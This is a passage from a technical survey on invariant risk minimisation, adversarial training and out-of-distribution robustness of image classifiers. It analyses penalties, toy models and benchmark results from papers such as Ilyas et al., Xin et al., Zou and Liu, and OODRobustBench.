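| Training, colour wrong 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does because its penalty depends on only one average per environment. When shape and colour are both +1, the IRMv1 model outputs 0.956, while the average label in the first environment is 0.946. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, it outputs 0.294, while the average label in the same environment is 0.385. The model is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel in the gradient.

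They cancel whatever the error rate of colour, so adding environments does not rule out the model. IRMv1 still selects it as long as colour is wrong in at most about 28% of the training data on average. In this example, ERM, exact IRM and IRMv1 all still classify by shape, so the harm is to confidence rather than accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digits coloured this way, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

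With limited data, sampling error can leave no useful model that satisfies the constraint exactly. This happens, for example, if shape predicts the wrong label for 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the images in three environments instead of 25% in each. If $\lambda$ is very large, a model trained with IRMv1 then outputs zero for every image.

In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) propose a fix for invariant risk minimisation. They first prove that its penalty in every environment is at most a constant times the total training loss. A large network that fits all the training data therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem with group DRO, which has little to correct once every group's loss is near zero.

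The repair squares the gradient for each example before averaging, so that opposite errors no longer cancel:

$$J_e=\mathbb E_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}L(w\,\Phi(x),y)\big|^2\Big].$$

One version penalises the sum of the $J_e$ plus their variance across environments. Another penalises the largest value over weighted combinations of environments, and allows negative weights so that they extend beyond the training data. In a small regression problem with two fairly similar environments, the second version reduced the error in the weights of the unstable features from 0.46 to 0.21.

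The gains on images are smaller. The variance version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% on coloured digits, and from 68.2% to 69.3% on average over four data sets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 75.9%, compared with 75.5% for IRMv1 and 76.7% for ERM. When labels are noisy, the new penalty is not zero even for the right model. In the original two-number problem, predicting $0.5X_1$ gives $J_e\approx0.19$ in every environment, and the penalty therefore pushes the outputs towards zero.

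### A stable feature that an attacker can reverse

Even if all these problems were solved, IRM would still not protect against adversarial examples. Suppose that an input has 10,000 coordinates, and that in every environment

$$x_j=0.03\,y+n_j,\qquad n_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad j=1,\dots,10{,}000,$$

with independent noise and equally common labels $y=\pm1$. A single coordinate is almost useless, since it has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the sum of all the coordinates has mean $300y$ and standard deviation 100. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly.

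An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with radius 0.06 can move every coordinate by 0.06 against the label. Each change is small compared with the noise, but together they shift the sum by 600, so its mean goes from $300y$ to $-300y$ and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A radius of 0.03 is enough to reduce accuracy to 50%.

IRM does not penalise a classifier for using these coordinates. The log-odds of the label are $0.06\sum_jx_j$ in every environment, so a classifier that outputs this number is optimal in all of them and has zero IRMv1 penalty. Its loss is also the same in every environment, so REx adds no penalty either. The penalty of Yoshida and Slavakis is small and equal across environments, because it measures the effect of rescaling the output, not of changing the input. Adding environments would only provide more evidence that the coordinates are stable. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the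 best invariant classifier uses every invariant feature by definition, so if IRM fully succeeded here, its classifier would have 0.1% robust accuracy.

The example can be extended with a feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time. An attacker with radius 0.06 cannot flip it, so a classifier that uses this feature alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. IRM still uses the 10,000 coordinates, because they lower the loss. Adversarial training of a linear classifier at that radius would give the sum of these coordinates no weight, because the attacked sum points to the wrong label on average.

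Colour in the coloured digits is the reverse case, a feature that is robust but not invariant. Turning a red digit green requires large changes to the pixel values, so adversarial training with a small radius does not train the network to ignore colour.

An attack also breaks the assumption that the relation between features and label is stable. In the theory of Arjovsky and colleagues, a new environment may change the inputs drastically, but the average label given its causes must stay the same. An attacker changes the input after the label is fixed, so a sum of $-300$ almost certainly meant $y=-1$ before the attack and $y=+1$ after it. Attacked data therefore fall outside the environments that IRM's guarantees cover.

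IRM can still help by accident if some of the fragile patterns also vary between environments. How much this helps on real images depends on what adversarial perturbations change.

### Do attacks exploit predictive features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the label but that people cannot see. They define a feature as a function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if $\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if

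$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is still positive when the attacker chooses the worst permitted $\delta$ for each input. The sum of the 10,000 coordinates is useful but not robust. After scaling, its correlation with the label is 0.95, and the attack turns this into $-0.95$.

Their main experiment builds a training set in which only such features are informative. For each image, they pick a target class at random and add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then label the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "cat" becomes a training example of a cat. To a person, nearly all the labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set classifies ordinary, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in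 real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also run the reverse experiment. They start from unrelated images and alter them until an adversarially trained network produces the same internal features for them as for the original training images. Ordinary training on the altered images gives a classifier with substantial robust accuracy. When they match the features of an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier has good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

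The experiments show that attacks can exploit predictive features, but not that all attacks do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as the visible ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

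Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write that networks fail both on adversarial examples and in new environments because they do not learn the essential causal associations. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks rely on informative but non-causal features. On this view, a method that finds the causes of the label should help against both kinds of failure.

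The two views agree that the patterns predict the label in ordinary data. IRM can detect a non-causal pattern only if its relation to the label varies between the training environments. Such a pattern can be perfectly stable, for instance if every camera records the same faint texture in fur, and IRM then misses it. A causal pattern can be fragile if it consists of many weak signals, like the 10,000 coordinates. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that non-robust features carry over to new images, but not whether they carry over to a new environment, because the training and test images come from the same source.

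### Three penalties on gradients

Xin and colleagues also look for a mathematical link between IRM and adversarial training. For a small radius, as in the expansion for Wasserstein balls, adversarial training is close to ERM plus

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_xL(f(x),y)\|_*\big],$$

the average size of the input gradients. Every image has its own perturbation, so the attacker can follow the gradient of each image separately.

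Domain-wise adversarial training, which Xin and colleagues propose, uses one shared perturbation $\delta_e$ for each environment. For each batch from an environment, the program takes one gradient step that raises the average loss, projects $\delta_e$ back into the allowed radius, adds it to every image in the batch and updates the weights. To first order, the rise in the average loss is the product of $\delta_e$ and the average gradient, so the worst shared perturbation adds

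$$\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb E_e[\nabla_xL(f(x),y)]\big\|_*$$

in each environment. This is the size of the average gradient, which is never larger than the average size.

The IRMv1 penalty contains a gradient with respect to $w$, not the input, but the two are related. Near a given input, a ReLU network computes a linear function $f(x)=a_x\cdot x+b_x$. Let $s=\partial L/\partial f$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. By the chain rule, the input gradient is $\nabla_xL=s\,a_x$, and the derivative of $L(w f(x),y)$ at $w=1$ is

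$$s\,f(x)=s\,a_x\cdot x+s\,b_x=x\cdot\nabla_xL+s\,b_x .$$

The IRMv1 penalty in environment $e$ is therefore

$$\Big(\mathbb E_e\big[x\cdot\nabla_xL+s\,b_x\big]\Big)^2 .$$

Like the penalty in domain-wise adversarial training, the IRMv1 penalty averages over the environment before measuring the size of the result, but it first takes the dot product of each gradient with its own input and adds a term from the network's biases. Xin and colleagues call IRMv1 a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty. They state the result for any activation function, but their proof assumes a piecewise linear network. The two penalties are also less closely related than "reweighted" suggests, because the dot product reduces each gradient to a single number, and either penalty can be zero while the other is large.

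Averaging over the images in an environment before computing a penalty can hide much of a model's sensitivity to attack. Suppose an environment contains two one-pixel images, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels are $+3$ and $-3$. With a radius of 0.1, adversarial training raises the first pixel and lowers the second, so both losses rise by 0.3. A shared perturbation raises one loss and lowers the other by the same amount, so the average stays the same and the domain-wise penalty is zero. If both pixels have the value 1 and the biases are zero, the IRMv1 penalty is also zero. If the pixel values are 1 and 0.5, the IRMv1 penalty is $\big((3-1.5)/2\big)^2\approx0.56$, although the model is no more sensitive to an attack than before.

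The same cancellation occurs with the 10,000 fragile coordinates. The attacker wants to lower them for one class and raise them for the other, so the gradients of the two classes point in opposite directions and average to zero. A shared perturbation does some harm at larger radii. Raising every coordinate by 0.06 makes the classifier label nearly all inputs positive, which reduces accuracy to 50%, whereas separate perturbations reduce it to 0.1%.

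IRMv1 matches adversarial training most closely when every environment contains a single image. Domain-wise adversarial training then becomes ordinary adversarial training, because there is nothing to average. If the attacker can only add $+\varepsilon x$ or $-\varepsilon x$ to the image $x$, the loss changes by $\pm\varepsilon\,x\cdot\nabla_xL$ to first order. The square of this change is $\varepsilon^2$ times the IRMv1 penalty without the bias term.

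Adding $\pm\varepsilon x$ to an image $x$ only makes it slightly brighter or darker, and an attacker would choose a far more damaging change. For an image with two pixels of value 1 and loss gradients of $+3$ and $-3$, to first order, brightening both pixels leaves the loss unchanged, while an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise it by $6\varepsilon$. Environments with one image each also defeat the purpose of IRM, since one cannot tell from a single labelled image how features and labels are related.

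### Domain-wise training on new domains

Xin and colleagues expect a shared perturbation to remove what the images of an environment have in common, such as a green background, but not the objects' varied shapes. They tested this on photographs whose backgrounds other researchers had replaced. In the training images, the backgrounds come from other pictures of the same class, so they help to predict the label. In the test images, they come from random classes. Domain-wise adversarial training classified 72.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 71.9% for ERM.

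The difference amounts to about 29 of the 4,185 test images and could be due to chance. If the two networks' predictions differed on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about half a percentage point. The experiment also had only one training environment, so the method used a single perturbation for all the images and could not exploit differences between domains.

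Tests with several environments give a better idea of the method. NICO is a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations. The coloured digits here are an average over three test environments, including the two easy ones:

| Training | Coloured digits | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
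| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Domain-wise adversarial training | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

Adversarial training with separate perturbations did not help with the coloured digits, as one would expect if colour is robust. Domain-wise adversarial training beat ERM there by almost 10 points, but only when Xin and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test environment. When they used only the training environments, it scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. On the other three data sets, its advantage over ERM was at most half a point.

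All of these accuracies are for images from new domains, and Xin and colleagues did not attack any of the networks. There is little reason to expect the training to protect against an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image.

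## What happens when models built for new domains are attacked

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (2023), Zou and Liu attacked networks trained with ERM and with six methods designed to generalize to new domains. These networks lost nearly all of their accuracy. Adversarially trained networks still classified about half of the attacked images correctly.

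### Attacks in a held-out environment

Zou and Liu used five data sets from DomainBed, a common test bed for such methods. One contains MNIST digits rotated to six angles from 0° to 75°. Another contains coloured digits in three environments, where the correlation between colour and label is +90%, +80% or −90%. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, PACS has pictures in four styles, and OfficeHome has 65 classes of object in four styles. For each data set, they held out each environment in turn, trained on the others and attacked the held-out images, then averaged the results. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 for digits and 4/255 for the larger images, for which the classifier was a ResNet-50.

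The methods take different approaches to handling new domains. MLDG sets aside some of the training data to imitate a change of domain during training. REx penalises differences in loss between environments. CDANN trains the network to produce similar features for each class in every environment, and RSC repeatedly switches off the features that the network relies on most. MAT and LDAT train on perturbations with a restricted structure. MAT builds the perturbations for many images from a few shared ones, and LDAT limits the complexity of the pattern within each perturbation.

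Zou and Liu compared these with adversarial training on the pooled environments, using ten PGD steps, and with RDANN, their own method, which adds a penalty for differences between environments. These are the robust accuracies under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | Rotated digits | Coloured digits | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
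| MLDG | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| REx | 0.2% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| CDANN | 0.9% | 8.2% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| RSC | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| MAT | – | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% | – |
| LDAT | – | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | – |
| Adversarial training | 93.4% | 51.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| RDANN | 93.5% | 51.1% | 44.9% | 48.1% | 28.6% | 53.3% |

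CDANN's slight lead over the other undefended methods is mostly an artefact of the attack. Its 3.0% on VLCS comes from a single held-out environment, where it scored 12.1% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, none of the first seven methods exceeded 1.4% on any data set, while adversarial training scored less than a percentage point lower than under PGD. Zou and Liu did not run AutoAttack on the coloured digits, perhaps because one of its losses requires at least three classes and this task has two.

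Zou and Liu did not attack IRM or group DRO. The method they tested that is closest to IRM is REx, which they describe as an approximation to IRM. Neither IRM nor group DRO perturbs images during training, and IRM lets a model use fragile features that are stable across environments, so both would probably score near zero too, but this is an inference.

Perturbing each image separately during training provides almost all of the protection. Adversarial training adds 52 points over ERM, and the alignment penalty adds another 0.1. On the four data sets with AutoAttack results, adversarial training and RDANN both average about 53.1%, with RDANN 2.1 points ahead on VLCS and 2.4 points behind on OfficeHome. Zou and Liu call RDANN's overall performance superior, but they ran each method only once per setting, so these differences could easily be noise. The failure of MAT and LDAT also fits the earlier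 argument against the shared perturbations of domain-wise adversarial training.

The gain came with a drop in clean accuracy in the held-out environments, from 76.2% with ERM to 56.0% with adversarial training on VLCS, from 82.2% to 66.7% on PACS, and from 66.9% to 45.3% on OfficeHome. These drops are about two to three times as large as the mean drop that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On both kinds of digits, clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

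### Colour survives the attack

The averages for the coloured digits combine two very different outcomes. When the held-out environment was +90% or +80%, adversarial training reached about 72% robust accuracy, close to the 75% possible from shape alone. In these cases, one training environment had a correlation of −90%, which nearly cancelled the positive correlation in the other. Colour was therefore almost useless in the pooled data, and the network had to learn shape.

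Adversarial training protected against the attack but did not help with the change of domain. When the held-out environment was −90%, it scored 10.2% both with and without the attack. ERM scored 9.8% in both cases, and REx scored 10.3% without the attack and 9.8% with it. These networks had learned to classify by colour, which a perturbation of 0.1 cannot reverse, so the attack barely changed accuracy, which was already far worse than chance. This environment also accounts for more than half of ERM's 5.8% average.

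### The distance to the new environment

Zou and Liu's theory separates these two problems. Let $R^{\text{adv}}_P(h)$ be the expected loss of classifier $h$ under attack on data from $P$. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in this loss that any classifier in the chosen family can show:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_h\big|R^{\text{adv}}_P(h)-R^{\text{adv}}_Q(h)\big| .$$

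There are $t$ training environments $D_1,\dots,D_t$, and $T$ is the unseen test environment. Let $T_P$ be the mixture of training environments closest to $T$, with weights $\lambda_j^*$. With high probability, every classifier in the family satisfies

$$R^{\text{adv}}_T(h)\le\frac1t\sum_i \hat R^{\text{adv}}_i(h)+\frac1t\sum_{i,j}\lambda_j^*\,d(\hat D_i,\hat D_j)+d(T,T_P)+\text{sampling terms},$$

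where hats mark quantities computed on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the average loss under attack, which is the first term. The double sum measures how much the training environments differ from each other. The term $d(T,T_P)$ is how far the new environment lies from anything that a mixture of the old ones could produce, and no amount of optimisation on the training data reduces it.

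The coloured digits show how large the distance term can be. If a classifier looks only at colour and the attack cannot change the colour, its error is 0.10 and 0.20 in the two training environments and 0.90 in the test environment. The average training error is 0.15, and the double sum is at least 0.05. The distance term is at least 0.70, because no mixture of the training environments gives this classifier an error above 0.20. The total is therefore at least 0.90, which equals the classifier's test error and is close to the adversarially trained network's error of 0.898.

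RDANN is designed to reduce the double sum. The distances between fixed data sets are constants, so RDANN measures them on the features the network computes. A second classifier is trained on these features to make its loss under attack differ as much as possible between environments. The rest of the network then learns features for which even this classifier has about the same loss in every environment. But changing the features also changes the distance to the test environment, which nobody can measure during training, and that distance may grow while the others shrink. This could be one reason the penalty helps so little.

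Zou and Liu also prove a bound for environments drawn at random from a larger population. For a loss between 0 and 1, one of its terms is $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2t)}$, where $t$ is the number of training environments and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With three training environments and $\delta=0.05$, this term alone is about 2.6, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative for data sets like PACS.

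A simple model of rotation shows the effect of distance. In the first environment, two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The second environment rotates both centres by an angle $\alpha$, and the third rotates them by $2\alpha$. The best linear classifier for the two training environments points in exactly the right direction if the middle environment is held out, but is off by $1.5\alpha$ if an end is held out. With $\|\mu\|_2=3$, a standard deviation of 1, $\alpha=30^\circ$ and an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 1, the error under attack is 2.3% in the middle and 13.1% at an end. Without the attack, the errors are 0.1% and 1.7%.

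RDANN's results on the rotated digits follow the same pattern:

| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean angle to the training environments | 45° | 33° | 27° | 27° | 33° | 45° |
| Clean accuracy | 96.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD | 90.8% | 94.7% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 89.0% |

Clean accuracy is two or three points lower at the end angles, 0° and 75°, than in the middle, and robust accuracy is roughly five or six points lower. Between 15° and 60° the differences are under a point. Only 0° and 75° lie outside the range of the training angles, so the drop may be due to extrapolation rather than average distance from the training angles.

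### Filtering and other changes to the training data

Changing the training data can also prepare a model for new domains. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared four such approaches on two language tasks and digit classification: adding data from other sources, augmenting the existing data with altered copies, using training methods that discount known biases, and filtering the data. The filter, AFLite, trains many weak classifiers on small subsets and removes the examples they find easy, which are thought to be the most likely to contain shortcuts. Only 10% of the data was kept after filtering.

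One language task was inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was answering questions about a passage. "Edited" inputs below have changes such as swapped characters or synonyms, and the scores are averages over six kinds of edit.

| Training | Inference, test set | Inference, new domains | Inference, edited | Questions, test set | Questions, new domains | Questions, edited |
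|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 63.8% | 32.9% | 59.5% |
| More sources | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 42.7% | 61.0% |
| Augmentation | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 32.4% | 60.5% |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 64.6% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 49.6% | 21.4% | 47.4% |

For inference, filtering gave the best accuracy on new domains and by far the worst on edited inputs. The filtered model was weaker overall, so these results are not evidence that removing shortcuts makes a model fragile. Compared with the ordinary model, it lost 27 points on the ordinary test set but only 15 on edited inputs, and it did slightly better on edited sentences than on the originals. An attack that searches for damaging word replacements needed an average of 51.1 queries to fool it, slightly fewer than the 53.6 needed for the ordinary model.

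The other three methods raised accuracy on edited inputs by at most 1.4 points. Adding more sources improved question answering on new domains by almost 10 points, but even this large improvement brought little added robustness to edited inputs.

On the digits, the filtered model was less robust than the ordinary one under all ten attacks, including PGD. Augmentation gave the most robust model, but the method used searches for perturbations that raise the loss, so it is close to adversarial training. Gokhale and colleagues also varied the number of training digits and found that accuracy on new domains and robustness rose together. But more data could raise both, so this correlation doesn't show that better accuracy on new domains causes robustness.

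### When adversarial training helps with a shift

The evidence is more favourable in the other direction, at least for some kinds of shift. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, prove that a model which resists small perturbations also does well on every distribution inside a Wasserstein ball. Suppose that perturbations of up to $2r$ change the loss on the training images by at most $\kappa$ on average. Then, with probability at least $1-a$, the worst expected loss over all distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of the true one differs from the training loss by at most

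$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln2+2\ln(1/a)}{n}} .$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of pixel values, $D$ is the largest $\ell_1$ distance between two inputs, and $n$ is the number of training images. The radius doubles because a shifted image may lie a distance $r$ from an ordinary image, which lies $r$ from the nearest training image.

The term $\kappa$ restates the equivalence between adversarial training and DRO over a $W_\infty$ ball. The sampling term is new and does not depend on the size of the network, but it is too large to be useful for images. For CIFAR-10, with $d=D=3{,}072$ and $r=8/255$, the power of $2d$ in this term has over 23 million digits. Even at $r=1$, the whole range of a pixel, it has over 23,000 digits. The theorem explains why robustness could help with small shifts, but it guarantees nothing about a real classifier.

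The experiments give better support. Yi and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks and tested them on images with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The CIFAR-10 results use the most severe of five corruption levels, and the ImageNet figure averages all five.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
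| CIFAR-10, all corruptions | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 67.0% | 51.1% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, changed contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| ImageNet, clean | 74.0% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet, all corruptions | 15.0% | 36.3% | 33.4% |

Severe noise probably moves many pixels further than the training attack did, so the theorem does not cover even these gains. But noise, like an attack, adds many small, unrelated changes to the pixels. Fog and low contrast instead shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a network that has learned to ignore small differences may then ignore the object. Yi and colleagues similarly suspect that these corruptions rescale the perturbations. They also found that accuracy on corrupted images first rises and then falls as the training radius grows, because a large radius lowers clean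 accuracy too much.

Two other papers report similarly mixed results. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares 6,466 network designs and reports that those with higher robust accuracy also tend to do better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, except when the corruption changes contrast. *CTBENCH* (2024) tests certified training, which aims for provable robustness, on corrupted MNIST digits. Accuracy on some corruptions conflicted with robustness, and a network's rank in certified accuracy poorly predicted its rank on corrupted digits.

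Yi and colleagues also perturbed the word representations of BERT, a language model, while fine-tuning it. A model trained on short film reviews by experts and tested on long ones by the public improved from 90.1% to 91.5%. One trained on telephone conversations and tested on letters improved from 82.5% to 84.1%. But when the model was trained to score the similarity of video captions and tested on image captions, $\ell_\infty$ training lowered its correlation with the correct scores from 84.1 to 83.1.

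### When it increases reliance on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, find that adversarial training can do harm when a shift breaks a correlation in the training data. They begin with linear regression on Gaussian data, where the target depends only on "core" features but "spurious" features are correlated with them. For weights $w$ with ordinary expected squared error $\sigma_w^2$, the expected loss under attack is

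$$\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma_w^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\sigma_w+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2 .$$

The attack adds a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest absolute weight for an $\ell_1$ attack, the Euclidean length for $\ell_2$ and the sum of absolute weights for $\ell_\infty$.

Suppose one spurious feature almost always equals the one core feature in the training data. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious feature has a dual norm of 1 for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Giving each feature a weight of 0.5 leaves the predictions almost unchanged but lowers the norm to 0.5 for an $\ell_1$ attack and 0.71 for an $\ell_2$ attack. Adversarial training against these attacks favours the split because the attacker must divide a limited budget between two features. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack the norm is still 1, because the attacker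 can change both features by the full amount. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it alone gives almost the same predictions with a norm of 1/3, so $\ell_\infty$ training favours using the spurious feature too. Ordinary training does not favour these weights. Any model that uses the spurious feature in these ways fails when the two features disagree.

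The team then compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten $\ell_2$ and ten $\ell_\infty$ versions with different radii, with ordinarily trained ones. On ImageNet-9, accuracy was lower for objects pasted onto random backgrounds than for objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class. This drop was larger than with ordinary training in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For a ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ radius, it was 18.9% of the accuracy on same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was also larger than with ordinary training for all the $\ell_2$ networks and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ ones.

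Moayeri and colleagues also compared two kinds of shifted photographs. ImageNet-C adds corruptions that damage object and background alike, and all the networks kept roughly the same fraction of their clean accuracy on it. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and positions, and the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction than the others. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the background as ImageNet-9 does.

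The result on ImageNet-C is hard to reconcile with the large gain that Yi and colleagues report, from 20% to 49% of clean accuracy kept on corrupted images. Their ordinary network may have been an unusually weak baseline, and their CIFAR-10 results are probably more reliable.

Otherwise, the two sets of findings are compatible. Adversarial training helps when the shift resembles the changes it trains on. Replacing a background changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, which puts the new distribution well outside the ball. Yi and colleagues note that their bounds do not apply to shifts such as the one from photographs to cartoons.

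A spurious feature can even improve robust accuracy as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25, mostly red for five of the classes and green for the others. When tint and class were more strongly correlated in training, ordinary networks were more accurate under attack on test images with the same correlation. Their robust accuracy rose by up to four times as much as their clean accuracy. An attacker with a small perturbation radius can't undo such a tint, so it remains a useful clue until the correlation changes. High robust accuracy on data like the training data therefore does not show that a model has learned the right features.

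The theory by Moayeri and colleagues does not explain why some of the $\ell_\infty$ networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible reason in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data and train a second classifier on the result. When the spurious correlation is moderately strong, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduce the second classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. When the correlation is very strong, they still do so if the core feature separates the classes more clearly. Ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, behaved similarly. All the experiments used artificial Gaussian data.

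### Robust accuracy on shifted data

A deployed, defended model may face an attacker and a change of conditions at once. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust models on data that differed from their training data. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used four alternative collections of images and 15 kinds of corruption. They attacked the models with MM5 because AutoAttack would have taken too long on so many test sets. MM5 is about 32 times as fast and gives similar results.

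The average robust accuracy fell by 18 points on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, by 20 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and by 27 points on ImageNet. These are some of the CIFAR-10 models under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean, original → shifted | Robust, original → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, generated images (2023) | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% |
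| WideResNet-28-10, HAT (2022) | 88.1% → 69.4% | 60.9% → 35.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES (2019) | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% |
| PreActResNet-18, one-step training (2020) | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that improving robustness on the original test set brings diminishing returns under distribution shift, because the most robust models lose the most percentage points of robust accuracy. The top model in the table loses 26 points and the bottom one loses 18. But the top model also keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58%, and keeps about 70% of its lead over the bottom model. Improving ordinary adversarial training is therefore still a fairly good way to improve robustness on shifted data.

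Some losses in robust accuracy are much larger than the averages suggest. Fog lowered robust accuracy by 30 points on average, and changes in contrast lowered it by 32. The same two corruptions also hurt clean accuracy after adversarial training. HAT, a variant of adversarial training, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the average model lost only 9. Testing on the original images alone would have missed these losses.

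For many shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted data is roughly linear in robust accuracy on the original data. Li and colleagues extrapolate this trend to predict that existing methods cannot exceed about 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet data. Extra data, data augmentation and larger models gave little or no improvement beyond what the trend predicts. But every model in the benchmark learned from a single source of data, so the benchmark does not test whether combining several training environments with adversarial training could raise that limit.

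## Treating each kind of attack as a training environment

In the work described so far, the environments were sources of data, such as photographs and sketches. A kind of attack can also serve as an environment, because the same images have different distributions under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, an $\ell_2$ attack and no attack. Risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in loss between environments, then trains a network to resist all the attacks about equally well. This improves resistance to some attacks not used in training, but REx has not outperformed $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training on the standard $\ell_\infty$ test.

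### Why protection against one attack does not carry over

Each norm permits perturbations that the others forbid. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_1$ attacker with radius 12 can change the colour values by a total of 12, enough to move twelve of them from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with radius 8/255 can change each value by at most 0.031, but it can change all 3,072 of them, for a total of about 96. Training on one attack therefore leaves out some of the perturbations that the other can make.

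Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on MNIST with a small fully connected network. These are the accuracies under PGD in each norm:

| Trained on | $\ell_1$, radius 10 | $\ell_2$, radius 2 | $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
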